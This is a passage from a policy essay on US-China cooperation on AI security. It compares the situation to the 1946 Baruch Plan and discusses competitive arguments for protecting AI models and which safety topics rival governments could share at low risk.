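American officials treated the bomb as a way to win. Baruch told the UN that a country would need more than words before it gave up "any winning weapons". In July, soon after the negotiations began, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* wrote that this undermined confidence in American talk of disarmament. In August, Truman signed a law that made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret and ended cooperation even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

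Gentler language probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered his scientists to speed up their bomb programme in August 1945, and his government didn't want foreign inspectors travelling around a closed country. The order of the steps was also a serious obstacle. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy those bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were building any.

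An AI agreement could fail for the same reason if the leading country demanded inspections before it accepted any limits on itself. The two sides could reduce the problem by taking small steps at the same time, such as exchanging chip counts on an agreed date.

The comparison has limits. In 1946 one government held all the bombs and most of the secrets. Today several private companies in the United States and China develop advanced AI, the two countries are only months apart, and some developers publish their weights. Neither side has a monopoly to give up, which may make a balanced deal easier. But AI research is much easier to hide from inspectors than uranium mines and large plants.

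### The case for a competitive argument

Governments may pay for security only if they think it will help them beat a rival. Arnold expects a national security argument to win over defence-minded members of Congress who would oppose ordinary regulation, and he would present the spending as a joint investment with the companies. The White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, included high-security data centres for military and intelligence agencies. If talk of China gets a data centre protected, the protection will also stop a terrorist from stealing a model there.

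The companies want public support in the form of energy, financing and relief from regulation. Lohn suggests that Congress demand assurances that they can protect their technology before granting it. His stated reason is again competitive, since he doesn't want China to benefit from American sacrifices. But the government could also attach safety conditions to this support.

A second argument for competitive security is that a country with a safe lead can slow down without losing it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that denying advanced chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner wrote elsewhere in his 2024 series that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal, because China would then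 have little hope of doing better by racing.

Bessent's conduct partly fits this argument. On the day of the distillation advisory, he said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us", and later that month he helped negotiate the incident channel. Confidence in the American lead may have made the talks easier to defend at home. In November, though, he said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way won't give up any of its lead to be more cautious, because it sees any loss of the lead as dangerous.

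The nuclear record is mixed. The United States offered the Baruch Plan when it was far ahead, and it agreed to a partial test ban in 1963 when it still had many more warheads than the Soviet Union. But the first treaty limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. A leading country may be more willing to offer a deal, but its rival may be less willing to accept one because that would mean agreeing to stay behind.

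Even talks about safety have a competitive justification. Chow reports that former American officials think the AI talks serve American security because they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument might persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and a delegation that expects the other side to collect intelligence will probably say less.

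### What could rivals share at low risk?

Rivals can work together on narrow technical subjects without much trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of such work: it might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or let someone cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper judges that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

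| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | A rival learns about sensitive hardware, or plants a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country promotes standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Someone uses it to build more dangerous systems |
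| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks | The tests reveal national secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

These judgements are about types of work, and the details of a project can change them. For example, a joint test for false or biased answers would reveal much less than a test of hacking ability. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that a hidden backdoor is less likely to go undetected.

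Some of this has Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare verification methods, which helped bring a treaty limiting nuclear tests into force.

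According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the two governments plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. This is one of the harder subjects on the list. General advice on running reliable tests should be fairly safe to share, but techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities are riskier because a developer can use them to improve its products. A common definition of a serious incident, which the new alert channel needs, would be easier to agree on.

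Bucknall and colleagues also list standards for protecting weights as a possible area of cooperation. Countries would agree on general requirements and on ways for a third party to check them, while each company kept its defences confidential. A government has good reason to help a rival protect its models if it fears what criminals or terrorists could do with a stolen one, but little reason if it wants only to win.
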